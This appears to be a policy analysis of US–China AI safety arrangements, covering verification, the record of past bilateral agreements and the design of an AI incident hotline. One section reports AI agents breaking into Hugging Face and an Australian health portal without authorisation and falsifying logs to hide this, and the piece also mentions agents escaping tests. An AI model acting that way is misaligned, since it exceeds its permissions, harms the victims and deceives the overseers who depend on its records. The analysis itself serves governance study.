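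*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three verification tasks: locating the computers used for AI, confirming that a known set of computers is not running a large training job, and checking that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. Locating the computers is the easiest, because the largest data centres are big buildings that use a lot of power. The other two tasks require some way to observe what happens inside the computers.

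Governments fear giving that access. Katzke and Futerman take up an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because an inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not enough to threaten security. For example, an American inspector who confirmed that a Chinese data centre was not training a forbidden model might also learn about the models being trained there.

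The problem is worst for technologies that have both civilian and military uses and are spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is therefore unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, which they expect to be large and separate from ordinary business. The expectation of separation looks weak in 2026, because the companies closest to such systems sell chatbots and coding tools and can use the same data centres for both. They also concede that their plan would be harder to carry out if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

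A non-binding text can still provide for checks. About 20 per cent of the formal non-binding agreements that Bradley and colleagues examined mention inspections. The United States and China lack a method of inspection that both would accept, and signing a treaty would not give them one.

### Which AI promises enforce themselves?

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats a capability race as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and the setting of standards as a coordination problem. Its creators chose these pairings, so they are not evidence of what governments want. Matching problems to games is still useful because "AI safety cooperation" covers promises that have very little in common. The judgements in this table are inferences from the arguments above.

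| Promise | Reason to break it | Would the other side notice? | Does it enforce itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use agreed terms and contact points | Almost none | At once | Yes |
| Warn of an AI incident that is crossing borders | Embarrassment, or clues about one's own systems | Usually, when the damage arrives | Largely |
| Exchange methods for testing models | Taking more than one gives | After each exchange | Yes, if the steps are small |
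| Keep people in major military decisions | Speed in a war | Rarely | Only in part |
| Slow or limit the training of frontier models | A lasting lead | Perhaps, at the largest sites | No |

Agreement on common terms or contacts is the simplest case. Once both states know which office to call, neither gains by calling another. They may still disagree over whose version to use, as they have over the name of the Dialogue, but once they choose one, the arrangement needs no enforcement.

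A warning about a spreading AI system largely serves both sides. The government that sends it may get help stopping the damage, and lowers the risk that the other government will mistake an accident for an attack. A government is most tempted to keep quiet when the incident would expose a secret programme, or when the failure stayed inside its borders and nobody abroad would know. States are therefore less likely to keep a promise to report near misses than a promise to report emergencies.

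Non-binding exchanges work if neither side has to hand over something large first. Bradley and colleagues describe a 2009 memorandum between the United States and China on research into energy-efficient buildings. If one side stopped investing or sharing results, the other could do the same and would lose little. The two governments could exchange test methods in a similar way, one at a time. Bradley and colleagues consider a binding agreement preferable when one side has to hand over something valuable before the other does its part.

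The incentives to keep military promises are mixed. No general wants a weapon that starts a war by itself, so both armed forces have some reason to keep people in charge in peacetime. That reason weakens in a war if waiting for an officer's approval means shooting second. *GT-HarmBench* includes a scenario, treated as a prisoner's dilemma, in which AI models advise a defence minister on autonomous strike drones. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. The limit in the scenario was verifiable, unlike the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

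A promise to limit AI training is the hardest to keep without outside checks, because breaking it could bring large gains and the evidence may be stored on a private company's servers. Each government would first have to know what its own developers were doing, and China's government has many more developers to monitor.

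## How have earlier non-binding US–China arrangements held up?

The United States and China have a mixed record with non-binding promises. Their talks on safety at sea have survived since 1998, though with long gaps. Chinese commercial hacking fell sharply around the time of a 2015 pledge to stop it, but the fall began before the pledge and did not last. During the balloon crisis of February 2023, China's defence minister turned down a call from his American counterpart, although the two countries had set up an emergency telephone line 15 years earlier.

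### Nuclear targets, 1998

At a summit in Beijing on 27 June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would stop aiming long-range nuclear missiles at each other. In the Chinese wording, the pledge covers "the strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control" (Beijing Review, 2009). Clinton said it would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch (Diamond, *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*). Jiang said it showed that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries" (CBS News, *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*).

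Outsiders could not check whether either side kept this promise, because nobody can see a missile's target setting from outside it. The United States and Russia had made a similar promise in January 1994. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), three of the four American missile types then held no target information, while the older Minuteman III, whose computer always needed a target, was aimed at open ocean. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* noted that neither government had let independent observers confirm the change, and the Minnesota Daily reported that, according to experts, crews could aim the missiles at cities again within minutes.

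Clinton also overstated the benefit. A missile with an ocean target can still be launched by accident, although it is much less likely to hit a city. China probably had little to change, since it was widely believed to store its warheads apart from its missiles.

Publicity seems to have been a large part of the motive for the missile-targeting pledge. *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998) reported that American officials were still trying to negotiate it two weeks before the summit. Washington had dropped a proposal to lift some of its 1989 sanctions in return for curbs on Chinese missile sales, and both sides needed something to announce. The South China Morning Post's *Pact 'to enhance security for both'* said a deal would have "little practical use" but could rescue the summit's public image.

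Neither government appears to have accused the other of breaking the pledge, but this is very weak evidence of compliance, because neither could expect to detect a breach.

### Maritime talks since 1998

In January 1998 the two defence ministries agreed to meet every year to discuss safety between their ships and aircraft. An admiral or general would lead each delegation, and the two sides could add working groups or special meetings.

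Unlike the other US–China arrangements in this section, the US Department of State's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) is binding. It uses "shall", mentions an "obligation" to consult and "entered into force" on signature. But the obligation is light because it depends on funding, a side that cannot take part only has to notify the other in writing, and either side can end the agreement on three months' notice. The agreement does not require pilots to keep any particular distance from other aircraft.

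Outsiders can easily tell whether a meeting took place but little else, because the details stay private unless both sides approve a summary.

The meetings soon fell behind schedule. The US Department of State (2002) described an April 2002 session as only the third annual meeting in more than four years. By then NATO had bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, in what Washington called a mistake, and a Chinese fighter had collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot. *US Return to Asia* (2012), a Chinese commentary published in translation by Watching America, complained that the two countries had made "no forward progress" in 13 years. It suggested that the collision might have ended differently if they had built better ways to regulate such activities.

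The longest break began in August 2022, when China stopped the meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

The revived talks seem fairly practical. Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reported that in November 2025 the two sides went through "typical cases" of encounters between their ships and aircraft. China also objected at that meeting to American patrols near its coast. A year later the delegations met in Shanghai for three days, in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) says that they reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters and agreed on topics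 for 2027.

US Indo-Pacific Command, which runs American forces in the region, says the talks "are not designed to resolve areas of disagreement". The talks may well have prevented accidents, but nobody can measure how many.

### The 2014 memoranda

In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol aircraft over the South China Sea. Three months later the two defence ministries signed one memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities and another on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet.

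The US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014) is voluntary throughout. Each side intends to brief the other on new strategies and policy papers, and can invite observers to its exercises with at least eight weeks' warning. Colonels should meet once a year to review the results, and either side can leave by giving written notice. Activities under the memorandum "should not occur at the expense of the interests of third parties", which is close to China's third-party principle, so American officials have accepted such wording before.

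Mira Rapp-Hooper and Bonnie Glaser, writing for CSIS, pointed out that outsiders would struggle to tell whether either side was following the two memoranda. Notification is voluntary, so failing to notify is not a breach, and neither side may disclose what it receives without the other's consent. They thought the best available test was whether either government publicised a dangerous encounter, which would mean the measures were not working as intended.

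The memorandum on encounters is easier to judge, since both crews see what happens and often film it. It first covered ships, using existing international rules. The two sides added air-to-air rules in September 2015, in the US Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters (Supplement)* (2015). Under these rules, aircrews should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", according to The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*.

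By Rapp-Hooper and Glaser's test, the rules later failed badly. The Pentagon counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade, according to the US Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific*. Including incidents involving other countries' aircraft, the total was nearly 300. China's embassy in Washington replied that the United States should stop spreading disinformation (BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

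Better rules would probably not have prevented most of these intercepts. China objects to American surveillance flights off its coast, even outside its territorial airspace, and Washington says international law permits them. A Chinese pilot who flies too close may be trying to drive the other plane away. Within days of the memorandum's announcement, China-US Focus' *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) predicted that the agreement was unlikely to prevent some future incidents because it did not address this dispute. American officials reported fewer dangerous intercepts after Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023. The rules had not changed, so orders from superiors seem a more likely cause.

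The Pentagon's count comes from one party to the dispute. Without the number of flights or safe intercepts, nobody can use it to work out how the risk per flight changed.

There is even less evidence about the notifications. Rapp-Hooper and Glaser wrote that Washington wanted to add missile launches, while some Chinese officers wanted notice of American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither side accepted the other's proposal. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, said in the US Department of Defense's *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS* (2024) that China had explicitly refused to discuss its military modernisation, including its growing nuclear arsenal. This does not breach the memorandum, which covers only what each side chooses to share.

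### The defence telephone link

The two governments agreed in Shanghai on 29 February 2008, after years of talks, to set up a telephone link between their defence leaders. Chinese officials said it was for instant contact on major issues, "especially during emergencies", according to Cao (2008), in *Sino-US deal on military hotline inked*. The two governments had not settled when they would use it. David Sedney, the American official who announced the deal, said this was something "we will have to develop with the Chinese", Space War reported. US Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated his Chinese counterpart on being promoted.

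The two ministries later wrote rules for crises. Under the text published by the USC US-China Institute, a side that receives a call request should reply in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively". In a crisis, the caller does not have to give the usual 48 hours' notice, and either side can propose a substitute if the official is unavailable.

When one government calls the other, it knows immediately whether the other has accepted the call, but the public finds out only if one of them complains, as the Pentagon did in February 2023.

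On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. The Pentagon immediately requested a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined (CNN, 2023). Five days after the shooting, China's defence ministry confirmed the refusal, saying that the "irresponsible and seriously mistaken approach" of the United States had not created "a proper atmosphere" for dialogue (AFP, *China confirms it refused US call over 'irresponsible' balloon shootdown*, 2023).

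China probably did not break any promise by refusing to talk, because the crisis rules allow a refusal. The rules therefore guaranteed little. National security experts told The Christian Science Monitor (*US-China conundrum*, 2023) that the two sides view crisis management differently. The Pentagon treated the tension as a reason to talk, while the Chinese ministry's statement said that talks required a good atmosphere.

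The refusal is weaker evidence about how the line would work in a fast-moving emergency. The United States had already shot down the balloon when Austin asked for the call, and Wei did not command China's armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission under Xi. China might accept a call meant to stop a battle. The two militaries have since begun talks on crisis communication, and their working group held its fourth meeting in Washington in early November 2026.

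### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, so China could still try to steal the plans of an American fighter jet for its air force, but it was not supposed to steal a design for farm machinery and give it to a Chinese manufacturer. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline for urgent cases.

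Compliance was partly visible, because intruders leave traces in their victims' networks. An investigator who finds a break-in still has to work out who did it, whether a government supported it and what the stolen files were for, and the evidence gets weaker with each step.

The best-known count of intrusions is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China or supported Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 compromises, defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network, with 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries or territories. The data came from FireEye's investigations, monitoring services and security products, so the company saw more in places where it had more customers.

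The number of intrusions FireEye documented fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly chart shows *active* compromises, so an intruder who stayed in a network for six months would presumably be counted in six monthly figures. That would explain how a single month could account for so many of the 262 compromises, and it means part of the decline could have come from companies finding and removing old intruders.

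Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) quoted American security executives and government advisers who thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. FireEye was more cautious. Its data showed the decline starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Activity dropped again before Xi's visit in September 2015, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

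Each of the possible explanations accounts for part of this pattern.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge itself | Intrusions stayed low into mid-2016 | Most of the fall came earlier |
| Threat of US sanctions | Obama authorised cyber sanctions in April 2015, and intrusions dropped that summer | Cannot explain the fall in 2014 |
| Public exposure and US indictments | The Justice Department charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the decline | The timing could be a coincidence |
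| Chinese military reform | Xi was centralising hacking units and punishing officers who used state resources for themselves | The largest reorganisation came only in December 2015 |
| Stealthier methods | One group replaced its tools, adding some that avoided detection, after a report exposed them | Successful stealth leaves little evidence |

According to NDTV, Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, gave some of the credit to embarrassment over a 2013 report by his own firm that had identified a Chinese army hacking unit, and to the indictment of five of the unit's officers. FireEye's analysts also credited Xi's reforms and described the pledge as one point in a change that had been under way for years.

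American pressure probably did more than the 2015 pledge itself to reduce Chinese commercial hacking, though their effects are hard to separate. In the weeks before the summit, Washington openly prepared sanctions, and Obama told business leaders that the hacking would "put significant strains" on the relationship if it continued. This gave Beijing a strong reason to make the promise and to be seen keeping it, at least for a while.

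Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, told FCW that China was reconsidering how to use hacking, not necessarily "packing up and going home". Some groups switched to targets in other countries. One stopped attacking organisations in the United States and broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using compromised American servers.

Even in the quiet period, FireEye found 13 groups that had broken into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan. One collected files on navigation software from an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. Missile designers and carmakers can both use navigation software, so FireEye could not tell whether such a theft was commercial without knowing who received the files. In April and May 2016, three other groups entered the networks of four companies in the semiconductor business, but FireEye saw no theft.

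The two governments reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017, but American officials soon accused China of breaking it. In November 2017, the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking that included a theft from the navigation company Trimble after the pledge was first made. The indictment did not allege that China's government had directed them. In November 2018, the US Trade Representative reported that China's commercial hacking had continued and become more frequent and sophisticated.

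The most direct accusation came in December 2018, when U.S. prosecutors charged two men from APT10, a group that had broken into companies managing other businesses' computer systems. According to the indictment, the men worked with a local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. China's foreign ministry said the United States had fabricated the case.

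The two men have not stood trial, so the charges remain unproven. But the alleged link to an intelligence service makes this case more serious for Beijing than the Trimble case. It also fits a common view among specialists that hacking moved from the army to the civilian intelligence service, which was more careful. If so, the drop in FireEye's figures was partly due to a change in who did the hacking.

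Public evidence indicates that detected intrusions fell after the pledge, but that commercial theft returned within about three years. It cannot show how much China would have stolen without the pledge, or whether Xi ordered the theft to resume or merely stopped preventing it.

### Cooperation against fentanyl

In 2026 the two countries were still cooperating on drugs under promises dating back to Trump's first term. In December 2018 Xi told Trump that China would control fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths, and in May 2019 China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under control as a class through a public rule. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States then fell to very low levels, but Chinese suppliers sold the ingredients to Mexican gangs, who made the drug.

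China suspended counternarcotics cooperation with the United States in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, along with the maritime talks. Counternarcotics cooperation resumed after the Woodside summit, and a joint working group first met in January 2024. In November 2025, after Trump agreed to halve a 20 per cent tariff linked to fentanyl, China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. Drugs were on the agenda again in the autumn of 2026.

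American officials say that Chinese companies supply most of the ingredients for fentanyl and that Beijing acts when tariffs force it to. Chinese officials say that their country has some of the world's strictest drug controls, that addiction is America's own problem, that China has helped out of goodwill, and that tariffs have damaged cooperation. The record partly supports both accounts. China acted in 2019 and 2025 during trade disputes in which it wanted concessions, but it also took further steps in 2024, before Trump imposed his fentanyl tariff.

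Overdose deaths are a poor measure of whether China kept its word. They fell by about a quarter in the United States in 2024, a year before the tariff deal. Wider use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and better treatment may explain much of the drop. Chemical seizures are not much better as a measure, because they may rise when the trade grows or when customs officers search harder.

### Two Cold War comparisons

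The United States and the Soviet Union used the hotline they set up in 1963 far more regularly than Washington and Beijing have used their defence link. Operators at both ends exchanged test messages every hour. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to explain that American planes heading towards a damaged US ship were not joining the fighting, which gave Moscow a reason not to misread what it saw on radar.

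The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement was binding and set rules for how captains and pilots should behave around each other. Naval officers did much of the work on it. FAS records that the United States proposed talks in 1968 and that Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow. Rapp-Hooper and Glaser note that it lacked the voluntary and confidential terms of the 2014 US–China memoranda. Serious incidents became less common afterward, and the two navies kept holding yearly reviews even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

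The American and Soviet navies still clashed when they disagreed about where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. Moscow said the ships had entered Soviet waters illegally, and Washington claimed a right of passage.

### Why some lasted and others lapsed

Arrangements seem more likely to last if each side can see what the other does, if working officials use them regularly, and if political disputes do not interrupt them. None of the US–China cases fully meets all three conditions.

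| Arrangement | Can the other side see a breach? | Regular use by officials | Survived political quarrels? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear targets, 1998 | No | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Maritime talks, 1998 | Yes, if a meeting is missed | Yes, with gaps | No, but they resumed | Still running |
| Encounter rules, 2014 | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Only in part | Uneven |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | Yes | Little known | No | Refused call in 2023 |
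| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly, and often late | For about two years | No | Theft fell, then returned |
| Fentanyl | Laws yes, shipments partly | On and off | No, but it resumed | Still running |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes, every year | Mostly | Lasted |

Detecting a breach is useful only if the breach has consequences. The Pentagon knew within days that China had refused Austin's call, but could do little except complain. The cyber pledge held best while Washington could trace hackers to named officers and was threatening sanctions. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, so another accusation probably mattered less to Beijing.

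There is better evidence that regular use helps an arrangement last. The maritime talks and the drug cooperation both resumed after long breaks, and officials did not have to invent a new procedure. The defence link had equipment and written rules, but there is little public sign that officials relied on it from week to week. However, officials meet more often when relations are good, so the meetings may be a result of stability as much as a source of it.

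Insulation from politics is the condition that US–China arrangements have met least. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* lists crises that disrupted military relations, including the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989, when Washington suspended them, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, and the 2001 collision. Either side can withhold a channel that the other values, and in 2022 China stopped the maritime talks and the drug cooperation partly because the United States valued them.

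Legal force does not explain the difference, because both agreements were binding. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement lasted, while the 1998 US–China maritime agreement had a break of nearly two years. In the Soviet case, the two navies' shared interest in avoiding collisions seems to have mattered more than legal force, and neither superpower made a habit of cancelling the navies' meetings to punish the other.

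In November 2026, the Shanghai maritime talks went ahead two days after Washington tightened its chip controls, a small sign that such talks had become better insulated from other disputes. However, neither leader wanted to spoil the summit that week, and China has stopped military talks over Taiwan far more readily than over chips.

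## How would a channel for AI incidents work?

Before Washington and Beijing could discuss an AI incident, a company would have to notice that its system had gone wrong and tell its own government. Officials there would have to decide that the other country should know, and someone in the other government would have to answer the call. As of late 2026, each country has some of the necessary laws and staff, but the two governments have not published a threshold for calling or named the offices that would talk. The company's part is probably the weakest. In the best-known case of the year, the developer took nine days to work out that its own AI agents were responsible for a break-in.

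*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024), published in Lawfare after the Geneva talks, proposed a hotline for AI incidents. Ruhl recalled that before the 1963 hotline, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) classes the new channel as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

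### Two intrusions in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks online by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were supposed to be taking part in a test. They falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and published a technical report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

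Australia's government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal, a site for health data. Al-Sayed (2026) writes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that some of the year's breaches came to light only months afterwards, and some only because companies reported themselves.

Break-ins like these look much like espionage to the victim. At Hugging Face, hundreds of programs got into a system without permission and covered their tracks. In Australia, the target was government data. Tracing an intrusion to a country doesn't show whether anyone there ordered it, and the people who could explain it may not yet know it happened.

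Neither case caused an international crisis, unsurprisingly, since Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". He called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

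*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes cases in which a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival was behind an AI system's actions. The rival government can't explain those actions that quickly if the company involved needs nine days to recognise its own agents.

### Reporting at home

Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States appears to have no general federal requirement of this kind. Al-Sayed notes that Washington only encourages companies to submit their models to the government, and that there is little independent monitoring.

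Some American states have gone further. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. But the law counts losing control of a model as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of a catastrophe. A company could argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face meets neither definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

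State officials may pass such reports to Washington, but these deadlines suit a regulator better than a diplomat who has to explain an intrusion the same day. Congress may add a federal reporting duty. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of large majorities for making companies report incidents to Congress. That would help with oversight, but Congress won't run the channel to Beijing, so companies would need to report to an executive agency with staff on duty at night.

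China's deadlines are much shorter. Rules from its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took effect in November 2025 and give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. But the rules seem to be written mainly for failures and break-ins on an operator's own network. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an Ohio hospital's network, the company's own network might be working perfectly, and it is less clear that the company would have to report anything.

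The Chinese government can probably get answers from a company faster than the US government can, once it knows which company to ask. But Chinese developers' safety practices vary. A column in Jewish World Review cites a count by Concordia, an AI safety organisation, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. Publishing test results is different from reporting accidents, but a company that does little testing is less likely to notice when something has gone wrong.

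### Which incidents deserve a call?

Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Before the September summit, American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

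The experts who spoke to VOA differ on the threshold. Triolo expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies these two ideas and the American proposal to five possible incidents. The answers are inferences, since none of the three has detailed rules.

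| Incident | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | National security threat (US proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a foreign software company and damage nothing | Yes | No | Unclear |
| An agent enters a foreign government's health data portal | Yes | Only if harm follows | Probably |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| An agent escapes a test but stays on its developer's network | No | No | Unclear |
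| Criminals use an AI model to cut off a city's power | Only if an agent broke in by itself | Yes | Yes |

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. Her description is the widest of the three because it would include the escape that stayed within the developer's network. Governments have the least reason to report that kind of event.

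Triolo's trigger could produce a lot of calls about trivial break-ins, and officials who get such calls every week may be slow to react to a serious one. Under Chan's trigger, a government that waits for serious harm may call too late to prevent a misunderstanding, because nobody knows during the first hours of an intrusion how much harm it will do. A channel could use both triggers, with a routine written notice for any confirmed break-in by an agent and an urgent call if the break-in threatens lives or essential services.

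Another approach is to judge an incident by how it would look to the other side. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a hotline that one government would use to tell the other if an autonomous system did something that could be mistaken for an attack. The hotline could also be used to warn of rogue AI detected anywhere in the world. Judging incidents this way comes closest to the channel's purpose, because an intrusion into an early-warning radar could be far more dangerous than one that costs a bank millions. But officials would have to guess what the other side has noticed and how it will interpret that, and they could easily be wrong.

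The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for the two governments to set up a way to define urgent safety concerns. A short list of examples may be easier to agree on than a general definition. It would also be easier to defend in Washington, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

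### Who makes the call, and who answers?

A week after Bessent's speech of 10 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The only named leads are for the Dialogue. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, identifies them as Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who are unlikely to be available to answer alerts around the clock.

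The United States has several offices that could run its side of the channel. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has people who understand the models. Jay Clayton heads the new Super Intelligence Force at the White House, where his job includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The State Department runs a risk reduction centre that exchanges arms control notices with Moscow around the clock. Washington has not publicly given the job to any of them.

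China's internet regulator already receives reports of cyber incidents, and the foreign ministry handles contacts with other governments. China also has a national computer emergency team that works with foreign counterparts and an AI safety association that connects research institutes but has no regulatory powers. As in Washington, the people who understand the technology and the officials who would speak to the other government work in different offices.

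Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a larger structure based on the maritime talks that the two militaries have held since 1998. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, with separate military and civilian parts. Its members would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

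Their plan leaves military AI in the physical world to existing defence channels such as the telephone link. Military officers would deal with a stray drone, while civilian officials would handle an AI agent inside a power company's network, at least until someone found evidence that an army had sent it.

At first, a small office that both sides use every week would probably be more useful than a large structure that takes two years to set up. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say the two governments need "a habit of talking" before that crisis comes, and the record of the maritime talks supports them.

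United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next session of the Dialogue, which offered the two governments a chance to settle some of this. By the start of December, neither appeared to have published a result.

### What would they tell each other?

Al-Sayed sees an advantage in the short, formatted messages that the American and Russian risk reduction centres exchange. Agreeing on a form makes officials think through technical and organisational questions before an emergency. An AI version could be short. The items below are an illustration, since neither government has published a draft:

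- when the incident began, and whether it is still going on
- which networks or kinds of equipment it has affected
- the internet addresses that the agent is using
- whether the developer can stop it, and what it has tried
- the name and number of an engineer who can answer questions

With the addresses, engineers in the other country could start blocking the agent immediately, without knowing how the developer trained the model or how its safeguards work. Officials should be able to answer "not yet known" to any question on the form, because requiring a full explanation will encourage them to wait until they have one.

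The two sides could exchange more detailed records later. A cryptographic fingerprint would help an official who suspects a cover-up check whether the other side has edited its logs since the first message. The sender calculates this short string of characters from the complete logs and includes it in that message. Changing even one line of the logs changes the fingerprint, so if the sender hands over the logs a month later, the recipient can check that they match the fingerprint. This doesn't prove that the logs were accurate to begin with, as the Hugging Face case shows, so it would be useful to compare them with records from the victim's network.

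The two governments could start the channel without sharing sensitive logs. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* recommends a working group that starts with low-risk information and moves on to closer technical cooperation. The governments could practise with old incidents that both already know about, since explaining those would reveal less.

### When nuclear or other critical systems are involved

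Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. The two countries' statements on human control of nuclear weapons don't cover how a warning would reach a president, or how long officials may spend checking it first.

An AI agent could cause a nuclear crisis without launching a missile. Al-Sayed points out that military command networks can be entangled with other systems, so an intrusion aimed at something else might reach them. She also cites the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which suggests that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences. A 2021 Chinese position paper, quoted by Lonergan, lists "strategic miscalculation" among the dangers of military AI.

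A hotline can't help if machines respond before anyone picks up. The experts covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* therefore combine a hotline with proposals to put nuclear systems off limits and keep consequential cyberattacks under human control. If a person has to approve a counterattack, the other government has at least some time to explain.

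Officials would also need to know in advance which warnings go directly to the two countries' leaders. Duty officers could alert both leaders' staffs at the first sign of trouble in a nuclear system, even if the cause is unknown, and leave less serious cases to technical staff. If every alert about a hospital or a bank interrupted a president, his staff would probably start filtering them.

### What is a call worth?

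As an example with invented numbers, suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent in a power company's network. Beijing thinks the intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It expects Washington to call after 80 per cent of accidents, but also after 40 per cent of attacks, because an attacker may want to look innocent.

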